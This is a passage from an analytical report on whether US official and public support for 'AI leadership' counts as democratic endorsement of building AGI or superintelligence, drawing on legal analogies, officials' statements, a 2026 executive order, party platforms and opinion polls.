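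Gorsuch replies that amusement parks are fun. He thinks the trip seems wrong only because the babysitter is using power that belongs to someone else. If one parent gave the other the same instruction, it might cover the trip. He sees the doctrine as protecting Congress from officials who want to take over its powers. He also objects that Barrett has no evidence about what people expect. A post on the legal blog Notice & Comment similarly describes her view as an empirical claim about how people give instructions.

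If Barrett is right, her point should apply to political promises as well as statutes. A president who wanted a machine that surpassed every human expert would presumably ask for it more directly than by asking to lead in AI. A defender of the premise has a good reply, which is that the AI industry routinely builds more capable systems, so AGI might arrive as one more annual improvement, unlike a jump from the grocer's usual 200 apples to 1,000. I find this only partly convincing, because the justices in the coal and tariff cases looked at how much the decision would change the country, and a small technical step could change it enormously.

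### Why the legal rules apply only by analogy

OpenAI and Meta are not the government's agents. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency as a relationship in which one person agrees to act on another's behalf and "subject to the principal's control". A company that trains a model with its own money for its own customers hasn't agreed to that. It also doesn't need Congress to authorize its work, because private research in the United States is generally legal unless a law forbids it. A company can therefore lawfully work on superintelligence even if no official has endorsed the idea.

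The rules would apply more directly if a federal agency decided to build superintelligence itself and cited a general instruction to promote AI. They could also limit an agency that tried to stop AGI, so silence in the statutes doesn't favor either side. If an agency tried to ban AGI under an old, vaguely worded statute, the companies would very likely invoke the major questions doctrine against it.

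The argument from leadership is about democratic approval rather than legality, but legal rules are useful evidence because judges have spent centuries deciding how much to read into a general instruction. They readily infer permission for ordinary steps, but become more reluctant as the stakes rise.

The comparison with medical consent also has a limit. O'Neill says informed consent is no use for choosing public policies, because a city can't adjust the purity of its water to suit each resident. Likewise, nobody should expect a company to get every citizen's consent before it trains a model. But her point about descriptions still applies to whoever decides on the citizens' behalf.

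### The tallest tower

A client tells a builder to make her the tallest tower in the world. The tallest existing tower is 800 meters high, so the builder plans one of 820. She never mentioned 820 meters, but he doesn't need to ask her about it. If a rival raises its own tower to 850, he can add another 50 meters, provided she can afford it. She asked for a tower taller than all others, so adding height to stay ahead is part of what she asked for.

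At 1,500 meters, the engineers warn that the foundations might not hold and that a collapse would destroy the neighborhood. He now has to go back to her and ask whether to continue, which is easy to do, because she presumably wanted the tallest tower only if it would stay standing. Even her agreement wouldn't settle the matter, because the neighbors would also be in danger and they never hired him.

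The Action Plan's call for "the most powerful AI systems in the world" is much like her instruction, and the premise is most plausible here. The call surely covers a model that beats the latest Chinese one. It arguably covers AGI in the loose sense in which some people think companies have already built it, since that may be only a small further step, like the next 20 meters of the tower. Superintelligence is more like the tower at 1,500 meters. It brings a new kind of danger, much of which falls on people who had no part in the instruction, and there is time to ask before building it.

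### The patient who wants "whatever works"

Hospitals used to rely on forms in which patients told their doctors to do whatever works. Courts are very reluctant to accept such forms, especially for anything beyond routine care, according to the Climate Change and Public Health Law Site's *General Consent*. The same site's *Blanket Consent Forms* says that such a form may protect a doctor from an accusation of battery but is worthless as the only record of informed consent.

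Two lawsuits over surgery illustrate the difficulty. In *Rogers v. Lumbermens Mutual Casualty Company*, a Louisiana woman complained that she had expected surgeons to remove only her appendix, but they had also removed her uterus and ovaries. In *Kennedy v. Parrott*, a 1956 North Carolina case, the court sided with a surgeon who found cysts on a patient's ovaries while removing her appendix and punctured them without express permission. *The Extension Doctrine*, part of an Army medical course, explains that it is usually more sensible to do a necessary extra procedure during the same operation. In a life-threatening emergency, the surgeon may extend the operation without anyone's consent.

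The surgeon has extra freedom because the patient is unconscious, waiting could do harm, and the new procedure is closely related to the original one. Of these reasons, only the harm of waiting might apply to AGI. People who expect a Chinese breakthrough within months think delay would be disastrous, but Congress can still vote in that time. An extra procedure also has to be something the patient would probably want, and Americans disagree about superintelligence.

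A deliberate waiver is harder to dismiss. Some patients know there are drastic options but prefer not to hear about them and leave the choice to the surgeon. Trump's promise to "do whatever it takes" to lead in AI might sound like this. But the patient risks only her own body, while Trump would be putting everyone at risk. O'Neill also thinks people should be able to withdraw their consent where possible, and she notes that a surgeon can't put an appendix back. Similarly, a later president can revoke an order on AI leadership, but he might not be able to shut down a superintelligence that has already been built.

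### The legislature that funds energy independence

If a legislature votes $20 billion for "energy independence", defined as importing no fuel, the energy department could spend the money on oil wells, solar farms, insulation or nuclear reactors. The vote endorses the goal and probably spending on such things in general. It doesn't endorse reactors in particular, since the department could reach the goal without them, and some legislators may have voted for the bill hoping for solar farms.

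A legislature can approve means it hasn't listed if it clearly leaves the choice to someone else. The Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets a president take such action "as he deems necessary" to adjust imports that threaten national security. In 1976 the Supreme Court held that this wording covered Gerald Ford's license fees on imported oil. The justices in *Learning Resources* distinguished that case partly because the 1977 emergency statute has no such wording. None of the official statements of AI leadership gives companies that kind of discretion over whether to build AGI.

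AI leadership, like energy independence, can be pursued in many ways, and its supporters want different things from it. But backing either goal could amount to backing a particular means if no other means were left. If engineers told the legislators that only reactors would end fuel imports, and the legislators understood this and voted for another $20 billion, they would find it hard to deny that they had backed reactors. Officials who kept funding AI leadership after coming to believe that it required AGI would find it just as hard to deny that they had backed AGI.

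## What officials knew and said about the companies' aim

Someone who claims that the government has approved of AGI could argue from officials' conduct instead of official documents. The companies have said openly what they are trying to build, and officials heard them and kept helping. On this argument, officials who knew the companies' aim and could have stopped them, but helped them instead, can't easily say afterwards that they had no opinion about it.

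The AI Now Institute makes a similar argument, but as a criticism. It describes the government under both Biden and Trump as the "chief enabler" of a race to AGI, ready to use investment, executive authority and "regulatory inaction" to push American companies ahead. That may well be a fair account of the effects, but whether it also shows that officials approved of building AGI depends on what they thought they were enabling.

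### What officials have said about AGI

Some American officials have expected AGI or superintelligence, some have doubted it would come, and some have been alarmed by it, but very few have said they want it.

The officials who expected AGI mostly worked for Biden. Ben Buchanan, who advised the White House on AI, said in March 2025 that transformative AI would probably arrive before the end of the decade, according to Understanding AI's *Nobody knows what to do about AGI*. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had already set up an exercise in 2022 on how an AI arms race with China might go, whose possible outcomes included the arrival of AGI, as The Verge's *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy* reports. In the summer of 2025 he told the podcast The Cognitive Revolution that very powerful AI within a couple of years was a "distinct possibility",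 though he did not think it was certain even by 2030.

Sullivan was also alarmed. A week before Biden left office, a reporter asked him to name the greatest threat to national security. He called Russia and China the easy answers and chose the speed at which AI would transform the world (Washington Examiner's *AI poses greatest geopolitical threat to US* (2025)). A few days later, in an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), he warned of lethal weapons in many more hands and huge job losses, but added that he was "not an AI doomer" and wanted America to stay ahead. The journalists, in their own words rather than his, summed up his view as a need to quickly perfect "a technology that many believe will be smarter and more capable than ...". That summary is about as close as any of these officials has come to calling for AGI.

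JD Vance has sounded both dismissive of AI risk and worried about it. In February 2025 he told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety", according to Transformer's *Trump’s AI executive order was inevitable*. Three months later he told the columnist Ross Douthat that he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which companies reach AGI in 2027 and it soon goes very badly. In the passages quoted in thezvi's *AI #117*, Vance worried about a world in which no bank account is secure and AI disrupts communications in space. But he also expected a "relatively slow pace of change" in the economy, with truck drivers getting more sleep and better wages. He probably would not have said that if he expected AGI within two years.

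The clearest doubters were two of Trump's advisers. One of them, David Sacks, wrote in August 2025 that "the Doomer narratives were wrong" and that predictions of mass job losses were "as overhyped as AGI itself", according to Lichtenberg (2025), in *Trump’s AI czar plants flag in ‘doomer’ debate*. He pointed to the close competition between companies, which he called "Goldilocks", and said people still had to prompt the models and check their work. But close competition is weak evidence against AGI, since five companies could reach it gradually and at about the same time.

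Sriram Krishnan went further than Sacks. He wrote in 2025 that the idea of imminent AGI had been a harmful distraction and was "now effectively proven wrong". Marcus writes in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that Krishnan was angry at having been misled when an *AI 2027* author later pushed back its date. Both complaints are about when AGI will arrive, so they don't show whether he favors building it.

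Trump is the most enthusiastic of the officials. On September 29, 2026, he promised to "never stifle the growth of a technology" that he expected to be bigger than the industrial revolution (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*). The comparison suggests something more powerful than a chatbot that writes decent emails, but it doesn't show whether he had in mind machines that surpass people, since electricity changed the world without being intelligent. His remarks in favor of "Super Intelligence" don't show this either, because the government now uses that phrase for all AI.

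Neither Scott Bessent nor Michael Kratsios seems to have taken a clear public position on AGI. But Bessent has taken powerful models seriously as a danger to banks, which became important in the spring of 2026.

### The order Trump cancelled in May 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to selected partners. Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with financial executives, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, suggested licensing AI models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, replied on social media that the president was not "in the business of picking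 winners and losers".

Officials then drafted a weaker executive order, under which companies could volunteer their best models for government testing up to 90 days before release. Trump backed out of signing it on May 21. Sacks had lobbied him, and Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had called him too, according to Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*. Trump told reporters that America was leading China and that he didn't want to do anything "that's going to get in the way of that".

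Twelve days later, Trump signed the version of the executive order with a 30-day window. Sacks and Ryan Baasch, Hassett's own deputy, had pushed for the order's clause on mandatory licensing, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*.

Trump's decision can't have been simply an endorsement of the companies' aim, because people pursuing very powerful AI lobbied on both sides. OpenAI and Anthropic, which talk about AGI more than almost anyone, had indicated that they favored the 90-day draft. Musk and Zuckerberg, who are also building advanced AI, wanted it stopped. The decision could still reflect support for more capable systems, since Trump saw an obstacle in the companies' way and removed most of it. Kahn describes Sacks as an "accelerationist" who thinks regulation would delay AI's benefits and let China win.

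The White House had also reportedly blocked Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos, on national security grounds. This suggests that its support for capable models had limits, although the restriction only covered who could use Mythos and didn't stop Anthropic from building a better model.

Trump can also be read as having given limited permission, since he knew that companies were building models with dangerous abilities and let them continue without a license. But that permission was narrow and easy to withdraw. Officials were looking at cyberattacks, and nobody asked Trump to decide about AGI. The clause limits only how officials may interpret one section of one order, so Congress could still require licenses, and a president could still try to do so by another route. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights,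 points out that the same section creates a government test for when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, which a mandatory system would need.

These accounts best fit a reluctance to regulate. CSIS concludes that the administration "still has little appetite" for regulating the industry. Sacks reportedly feared that voluntary testing would turn into licensing in practice, slow down releases, and give a later president something to make compulsory. The same objections could apply to a rule about drones or food additives. The officials involved argued about how long the government should have a model, whether companies could refuse, and which agency should be in charge, but no one in these accounts argues about whether to build machines that surpass people.

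The administration began by mocking worries about safety, but it asked for safety tests once it faced a specific danger. Transformer argues that the order was inevitable because sufficiently capable models turn even opponents of regulation into "begrudging regulators". That overstates the significance of a voluntary 30-day window. The Hoover Institution makes a more modest claim, that the administration wanted to see what frontier models could do without slowing American labs. Official inaction therefore doesn't necessarily show approval, because officials may just not have seen a reason to act yet.

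### When tolerance counts as endorsement

Suppose a tenant writes to his landlord that he plans to knock down the kitchen wall. She doesn't answer, and he knocks it down. Her silence doesn't show that she agreed if the letter went to the wrong address, or if the lease lets him remodel as he likes, since then she couldn't have stopped him. If he had written instead that he was taking up the violin, her silence wouldn't show approval either, because she would have had no particular reason to reply.

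Official tolerance of AGI counts as endorsement only if officials knew the companies' aim, could have stopped them from pursuing it, and had reason to speak.

Officials knew the companies' aim. They read the companies' submissions to the government in 2025, and they also heard about the aim in person. Sullivan met the leaders of all the frontier labs while he was in office. In September 2025, Sam Altman told a German newspaper that AI could plausibly make discoveries beyond human ability in a couple of years, and that this would start to feel like superintelligence. Fortune (2025) reported the remark alongside his visit to a Texas data center that OpenAI and its partners were building for Stargate, an infrastructure project that Trump had approved. In January 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay warning that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" (Axios, *Behind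 the Curtain*, 2026).

Officials can know that a company is trying to build AGI, and support its work, without believing it will succeed or having a policy on AGI. Sacks and Krishnan were in roughly this position in 2025. They knew that the companies talked about AGI, but they thought the talk was overblown. That excuse became weaker over time. After Mythos prompted an urgent meeting between the treasury secretary and bankers, an official who still saw the companies' forecasts as marketing at least had reason to check them.

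It is less clear whether officials could have stopped the companies. They can hinder a company, as Anthropic found when it tried to expand access to Mythos. Trump said "I would" when asked whether he would consider using powers such as the Defense Production Act on AI, according to MEAWW's *Trump calls AI 'bigger than the internet', raises concerns about Anthropic*. But that 1950 law mainly lets a president direct companies to fill government orders first, so it is better suited to getting things built than to preventing them. A ban under another old statute could conflict with the major questions doctrine, though Trump could ask Congress for a new law.

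When Douthat asked Vance whether the government could pause AI development if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. He was worried that stopping American companies wouldn't stop superintelligence. An official with that worry might allow research he would rather prevent. If that is why the government tolerates AGI research, its tolerance is poor evidence that it wants AGI built.

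That defense would be stronger if the administration had tried hard to negotiate an end to the race. It did agree with China in September 2026 to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, but Trump then said he hadn't wanted to do anything with China on AI ("Why would I want to do anything?"), because America was ahead.

Officials had reason to comment on the companies' aim, as governments normally do when a product carries a warning of catastrophe. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Anthropic's leaked prospectus for investors warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". AI company leaders were also asking for caution. Amodei had called that month for the leading companies to slow down, and Musk and Altman wanted safety measures to have time to catch up. OpenAI had just halted the release of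 a new model over safety concerns.

One reason Sullivan gave on the podcast for saying little was that the existential questions were "too imponderable at the moment". He thought that working through nearer problems such as cyberattacks would prepare the government for the larger ones. That was reasonable in the summer of 2025, but silence is harder to defend on those grounds now that the companies have asked for a slowdown.

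By September 2026 Trump wasn't silent. He knew what the companies were warning about, had some power over them, and promised not to limit the technology. His case meets the conditions about as well as any real case is likely to. But the safety accord he made with the companies that day mentions future "laws or regulations", so he kept the option of changing his mind. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility".

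Meeting the conditions shows only that the official permitted the work. If the landlord reads the letter and doesn't object, though she could and has every reason to, she has probably let the tenant go ahead. But she may not care whether the kitchen has a wall, and she would have to want the project done to fully endorse it.

### Aims a government helps without sharing

Governments tolerate many private aims they don't share, and actively help with some. American law protects parties that want to abolish much of the government, and the postal service delivers their leaflets. Churches that hope to convert the whole country pay no income tax. When SpaceX began regular cargo flights to the International Space Station in 2012, NASA knew that Musk was already talking about a colony on Mars, but it had hired the company to deliver cargo.

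Much of the government's help to AI companies, such as help with electricity for data centers, supports both the products people already use and attempts to build superintelligence. In September 2025 Trump told a dinner of technology leaders that "we're making it very easy for you in terms of electric capacity" (Trump (2025), in *Remarks Prior to a Dinner for Technology Business Leaders*). At the Texas site Altman said that all the planned construction "still won't be enough to serve even the demand of ChatGPT". An official could therefore want all those data centers built and have no interest in what OpenAI hopes to build after ChatGPT.

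A weakness of the comparison with churches and Mars colonies is that neither threatens to kill everybody. A government can leave harmless or far-fetched ambitions alone because little depends on its opinion of them. If a company announced that it was building a nuclear weapon in Nevada, and the government arranged for the electricity, we wouldn't accept that the government was merely tolerating the project.

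That objection is a good one, but it shows that officials would be to blame if things went wrong, and people can be to blame for something they never approved. A mayor who ignores an engineer's warnings about a bridge is responsible when it falls, but her negligence doesn't mean the city had decided to do without a bridge. Similarly, if AGI turns out to be as dangerous as some of its builders fear, the officials who helped them will be seriously at fault. It would be odd if their negligence also gave the companies a democratic mandate.

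Government help would be evidence that officials endorsed the companies' aim if they gave it *because* of that aim. If the Energy Department offered cheap power only to companies that could show progress toward superintelligence, and turned away a company with many customers but no such plans, it would be hard to describe the policy as anything but support for superintelligence. The help that Trump described to the technology leaders came with no such condition.

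### Whether the government has one view of AGI

So far this report has used "the government" to refer to a number of people who disagree. Krishnan thought the idea of imminent AGI had been proved wrong in the same year that Vance was reading *AI 2027* and worrying. No single policy on AGI could express both views, because if Krishnan was right, the government had little to endorse or oppose yet, whereas if Vance's worries were justified, it needed to decide whether it would ever stop.

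The administration is also divided over oversight. Bessent and Wiles have worked behind the scenes for some of it, according to *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026), while Sacks and Emil Michael of the Pentagon are wary of anything that might slow companies down. This is a separate dispute, since two people who both expect superintelligence could easily disagree about a testing rule. But it makes official behavior even harder to interpret, because the June order was a compromise between officials on both sides and may include clauses that some of them disliked.

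Scott Kupor, one of the leaders of Trump's Super Intelligence Force, denies that the disagreements matter. "There is no daylight between the president and anyone else", he told Curi, because they all know that "we need to win". They may all agree on that and still disagree about whether winning requires building AGI, or whether anyone can build it.

A dispute between Sacks and Bessent doesn't prevent the administration from having a policy, because the Constitution gives the executive power to the president and his advisers only advise. But Trump's own remarks don't settle whether the administration supports building superintelligence. He has been delighted with AI in general and briefly nervous that it might become "too super", but he has never clearly said whether he wants a machine that surpasses every human expert, and his advisers' expectations can't substitute for his decision.

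The two administrations also differed, and their differences are perhaps the most useful evidence. Under Biden, a small White House team took seriously that AI improved with more computing power, and moved early to restrict exports of advanced chips (ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*). Biden's senior officials told Axios in private that they had calculated every move to keep China from getting ahead. So a belief in very powerful AI did influence policy, even where the public documents didn't mention AGI. But trying to keep the technology from China doesn't show that officials wanted it themselves, and Sullivan thought Trump should also try to work with China on a global framework for AI.

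About a week after the White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, Sullivan praised much of it. He told The Cognitive Revolution that the plan reflected a bipartisan consensus on several critical points, including the investment America needed to stay ahead at the frontier. Sullivan had spent years planning for the possibility of AGI, while Sacks, who had helped write the plan, called AGI overhyped that August. If both men could support the same policy of staying ahead, we can't infer from it what the government thinks about AGI.

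## What voters were asked and what they endorsed

About 77 million Americans voted for Donald Trump in November 2024, and three days into his new term he made AI dominance national policy. The argument from leadership connects the vote to the policy through its last premise, that officials' endorsements count as the voters' own.

An official policy could count as the public's choice in two senses. The first is that officials chose it with the authority to decide for the public. If Congress raises the retirement age, the country has decided to raise it, even if most voters hate the idea, because voters elect Congress to make such decisions. The second is that voters wanted the policy. Someone who says that Americans voted for AI dominance is making this second claim, which could be false.

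### What winning an election shows

Political scientists use the term "theory of the mandate" for the claim that an election shows support for the winner's policies. Its best-known critic is Robert Dahl of Yale, who wrote the article "Myth of the Presidential Mandate" (1990). In an earlier lecture, *The Pseudodemocratization of the American Presidency* (1988), Dahl traced the theory to Andrew Jackson. In 1832 Jackson vetoed a bill to renew the charter of the Bank of the United States, and the bank became the main issue in that year's election. When Jackson won, even some of his opponents privately took the result as approval of his policy.

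Few later presidents had as good a case for claiming a mandate. After Ronald Reagan's victory in 1980, his running mate announced "a mandate for peace and freedom; a mandate for prosperity" and several others. Reagan had won 50.9 percent of the vote, and many of his supporters cared more about removing Jimmy Carter than about Reagan's policies.

Dahl broke the theory into four steps. First, an election gives the winner legal authority. Second, it shows whom the largest group of voters preferred as president. Third, it shows that a majority preferred him *because of* his policies and want him to carry them out. Fourth, his policies should therefore prevail when Congress disagrees. Dahl accepted the first two steps but doubted the third, on which the fourth depends, because a ballot records a name and no reasons.

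Surveys can reveal some of voters' reasons. Dahl relied on the political scientist Stanley Kelley, who studied the landslides of Lyndon Johnson in 1964 and Richard Nixon in 1972. Some of the winners' main policies had the support of large majorities of the voters who cared about them. But no more than 21 percent of respondents gave any one of those policies as a reason for liking the winner or his party.

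Trump won 49.8 percent of the vote in 2024, which Dahl would not have accepted as evidence of a mandate. AI probably won him few of those votes. As late as August 2026, Axios' *Democrats' AI strategy is MIA* (2026) assumed that AI was not a top issue for most voters, except where data centers affected electricity costs.

Even voters who care a lot about policy can't express a view on each issue with one vote. Suppose five voters are choosing between two candidates, Adams and Baker, who disagree about taxes, immigration and AI. Two of the voters agree with Baker about everything. The other three each agree with Baker about one issue, a different one for each voter, and with Adams about the other two. If they all vote for the candidate they agree with on more issues, Adams wins by three votes to two. Yet on every issue, including AI, three of the five voters agree with Baker. Ostrogorski's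 paradox is that a candidate can win while holding the minority position on every issue.

Legislators also vote on many measures at once. Congress passed its 2021 statute on AI leadership as part of the annual defense bill, so a senator may have voted for the bill because of other provisions, such as soldiers' pay.

Under the mandate theory, as Kelley states it, governments also should not make major innovations, except in emergencies, until the electorate has had a chance to consider them in an election. Building a machine that surpasses every human expert would surely be a major innovation. Anyone who relies on the theory to show that voters approved of AI leadership should accept this restriction too.

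### Deciding what nobody foresaw

The premise is easier to defend in its other sense, that officials decide on the public's behalf. Nobody asked Americans in the 2000 election how to respond to the attacks of September 11, 2001, but George W. Bush still had the authority to respond. Elections would be of little use if officials could act only on questions raised in the campaign. The eighteenth-century politician Edmund Burke went further and told his constituents that he would not sacrifice his judgment to their opinion.

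Dahl thought that an election gives a president "the legitimate authority, right, and opportunity" to try to get his policies adopted by constitutional means, and gives members of Congress the same. On this view, Trump and Congress could decide to build superintelligence without having campaigned on it, and if they passed a law to do so, the decision would have democratic authority even if most of the public opposed it.

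This defense is convincing, but it requires officials to make the decision. So far they have promised leadership and let the companies continue, and neither amounts to a decision to build AGI. If officeholders leave an unforeseen question open, their authority to decide it doesn't pass to OpenAI or Meta.

### What the 2024 platforms said

A party platform is the closest thing American voters have to a written list of what a party would do. None of the twenty promises that open the Republican Party (2024) platform is about AI. They include sealing the border, ending inflation and keeping the dollar as the world's reserve currency.

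The platform mentions AI later, in two sentences between passages on cryptocurrency and space. Republicans promised to repeal Joe Biden's "dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation", which they said imposed radical left-wing ideas. In its place they offered support for "AI Development rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". Both sentences fall under a promise to lead the world "in Emerging Industries", so voters could have inferred that the party wanted to lead in AI. The platform does not mention AGI or superintelligence.

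Trump kept the promise in January 2025, when he revoked Biden's order and issued his own, which named human flourishing among its purposes. Voters in 2024 more plausibly endorsed that repeal than any other AI policy.

The passage on space commits the party to sending astronauts back to the Moon "and onward to Mars", which shows that the drafters were willing to name an ambitious technical goal when they had one in mind. They gave voters no indication of where the party stood on building superintelligence.

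The Democratic Party wrote more about AI, mostly about safety. Its platform describes AI as having "extraordinary potential for both promise and peril". Democrats promised to ban voice impersonations, fund research on AI safety and invest in the AI Safety Institute so it could develop ways of "evaluating dangerous capabilities". The section on AI doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence either.

The Democratic platform is weak evidence of what Kamala Harris's voters wanted from AI. It was nonbinding, and Cohen and Bradner (2024) reported in *The 2024 Democratic Party platform features a lot of Joe Biden* that the party did not update it after Biden left the race, so it still lists what he would do in a second term. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, complained in *Democratic Platform Nails AI Strategy But Flubs AI Tactics* (2024) that apart from the ban on voice impersonations,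 the AI policies seemed to lack any means of enforcement.

Britain's Labour Party was more specific that summer, promising in its 2024 manifesto "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The promise doesn't mention AGI, but it is about the companies trying to build it. Manifestos also carry more weight in Britain, where by convention the House of Lords does not block bills promised in the governing party's manifesto. Labour won a large majority of seats with only about a third of the vote, so Dahl's doubts apply there too. Still, a British minister who wanted to regulate those companies could cite a promise that voters had a chance to read, while an American official who said that voters had backed superintelligence would have no similar text to cite.

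### Support for leading, and what it costs

Polls might show what voters think about superintelligence, even if elections and platforms don't. A defender of the argument from leadership could say that Americans plainly want their country to lead in AI, and that their support extends to whatever leading requires.

*Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), from the policy research institute RAND, reports that 72 percent of Americans rated the importance of US leadership in AI at 6 or higher on a scale from 0 to 10, including 37 percent who gave it a 10. RAND asked whether the public shared the administration's view of the AI race and concluded that the answer was "a resounding yes".

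Support looks weaker in Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), where respondents chose from a list of words. Forty-three percent said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI, 34 percent said it was somewhat important, and 22 percent said it was not too or not at all important. Among those aged 65 and over, 56 percent said it was extremely or very important, compared with 26 percent of those under 30.

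Neither question mentioned any downside of leading or described what a leading country would build. When pollsters include a trade-off, most people choose caution. In a Gallup survey, 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 percent wanted faster development even if it meant fewer rules. Gallup's partner was the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that is very concerned about falling behind China, so a sponsor's wish to slow AI down is unlikely to explain the result.

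Most voters still favored caution when a poll question mentioned China. In a Fox News poll of registered voters, conducted mostly by telephone, about 8 in 10 favored developing AI carefully to manage the risks (Fox News, 2025), while 2 in 10 preferred to advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025). The wording slightly favored the careful option, because that option did not mention that China might pull ahead.

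Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports on a survey by the polling firm Change Research in which a majority still preferred stricter rules when the question warned that the United States might lose its AI lead. In an earlier survey by the same firm, a majority had supported keeping that lead and slowing China's progress. Swartz concludes that voters want both safety and the lead, and that most choose safety when they can't have both.

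America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling effort, found that more Americans feared the Chinese Communist Party leading the world in AI than feared rapid AI development at home. It concluded that the threat from China can weaken support for restrictions, but that rapid development remained a minority position.

Respondents were also lukewarm about the official goal when they read it in an official's own words. In *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*, Toscano and Stone (2026) showed voters an unattributed quotation from David Sacks. He had said that the country must "do everything we can to help our companies win", which meant removing red tape and having the most AI infrastructure. Thirty-five percent agreed and 21 percent disagreed, so nearly half did neither.

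### When the question describes the machine

All these questions are about AI in general. In the fall of 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, paid for a survey that asked specifically about expert-level and superhuman AI. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the report by the polling firm Bryson Gillette, includes the definitions that respondents read. "Superhuman AI" meant systems that significantly exceed the best human performance "across virtually all cognitive tasks", which is superintelligence in the strict sense. "Expert-level AI" meant systems that can pursue complex goals on their own and match skilled experts across a wide range of tasks, which is close to AGI.

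The firm then asked how companies should develop each kind. For superhuman AI, 64 percent said either that nobody should ever develop it or that developers should first confirm they can control it and make it safe. Only 16 percent would let companies develop it through normal business processes or as quickly as possible, and another 16 percent gave answers the firm classed as ambiguous. People were slightly less cautious about expert-level AI, with 56 percent saying that nobody should ever develop it or that developers should confirm control and safety first.

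Only some of the 64 percent oppose superintelligence in principle. Of the whole sample, 30 percent said nobody should ever develop it. The other 34 percent might accept it if someone could show it was safe, which no company has done. The poll is therefore good evidence that most people did not approve of what the companies were doing in 2025, but much weaker evidence that they wanted a permanent ban.

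The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes a poll in which 82 percent of likely voters agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. Republicans and Democrats differed by one point. The institute favors regulation. Respondents could only agree, disagree or say they weren't sure, and people tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them, so the true figure may be lower.

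The table puts the main polls together, with the questions that cost nothing at the top.

| Poll | Who answered | What the question asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, spring 2025 | 2,000 adults | How important is it for the US to lead the world in AI? | 72% gave 6 or more out of 10 |
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | 3,488 adults | The same, for developing AI | 43% extremely or very, 34% somewhat |
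| Gallup | US adults | Keep safety rules even if AI is slower, or put speed first? | 80% rules, 9% speed |
| Fox News, December 2025 | 1,001 registered voters | Develop carefully, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China? | About 80% carefully, 20% rapidly |
| Change Research, from Swartz, April 2026 | 2,702 registered voters | Stricter rules even if China might take the lead? | Majority for stricter rules |
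| Bryson Gillette, September–October 2025 | 2,000 adults | How should superhuman AI be developed? | 64% never or only once safe, 16% as usual or faster |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | No smarter-than-human AI until companies show control? | 82% agree, 8% disagree |

One poll asked voters about a race between countries to get very powerful AI. In the June 2024 survey, cited by the Center for AI Policy, 75 percent of voters preferred a careful, controlled approach over moving as fast as possible "to be the first country to get extremely powerful AI".

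### One hundred voters

A majority of voters can want America to lead in AI while a majority also opposes building superintelligence. If 72 out of 100 voters think it is important for America to lead in AI, as in RAND's poll, and 64 don't want anyone to build superintelligence, at least until it is safe, as in Bryson Gillette's, then at least 36 must hold both views.

The overlap is smallest if all 28 voters who don't care about leadership are among the 64 who oppose superintelligence. The other 36 opponents must then be among the 72 who want to lead.

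| | Against building superintelligence for now | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership is important | 36 | 36 | 72 |
| Leadership is not important | 28 | 0 | 28 |
| Total | 64 | 36 | 100 |

So at least 36 of the 100 hold both views, and as many as 64 could if every opponent of superintelligence also wants America to lead. Even if only 36 do, anyone who treated support for leadership as support for building superintelligence now would misjudge half of the people who want America to lead.

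The minimum depends on what counts as wanting to lead. If it means calling leadership extremely or very important, as 43 percent did in Pew's survey, only 7 voters in 100 would have to hold both views. The two figures in each calculation also come from surveys of different people at different times.

Bryson Gillette's survey avoids that problem because it put both kinds of question to the same people. 59 percent said that competing with other countries was a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and 64 percent said that nobody should develop it yet or ever, so at least 23 percent must have said both. Those answers can be consistent, since someone can see a good reason to develop superhuman AI and a better reason to wait or never do so.

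The polls on safety and China suggest that many people who hold both views would give up the lead if they came to believe that leading required superintelligence. But the pollsters asked about rules and speed, not about what people would do if China were about to build a superintelligence. A frightened public might answer that question quite differently.

### The 2026 midterms

The midterm elections of November 3, 2026 came five weeks after Trump renamed AI. An October poll by the Associated Press and NORC found that 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and had little confidence in either party to manage it (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026). *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control. Four days before the vote, *Superintelligent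 AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) described a new study in which more than half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

A voter who felt this way had no obvious way to express it. American parties don't write new platforms for midterms, and Axios complained in August that Democrats, who hoped to win both houses of Congress, had given almost no guidance about their plans for AI. Voting against Trump's party therefore didn't mean voting for any particular alternative.

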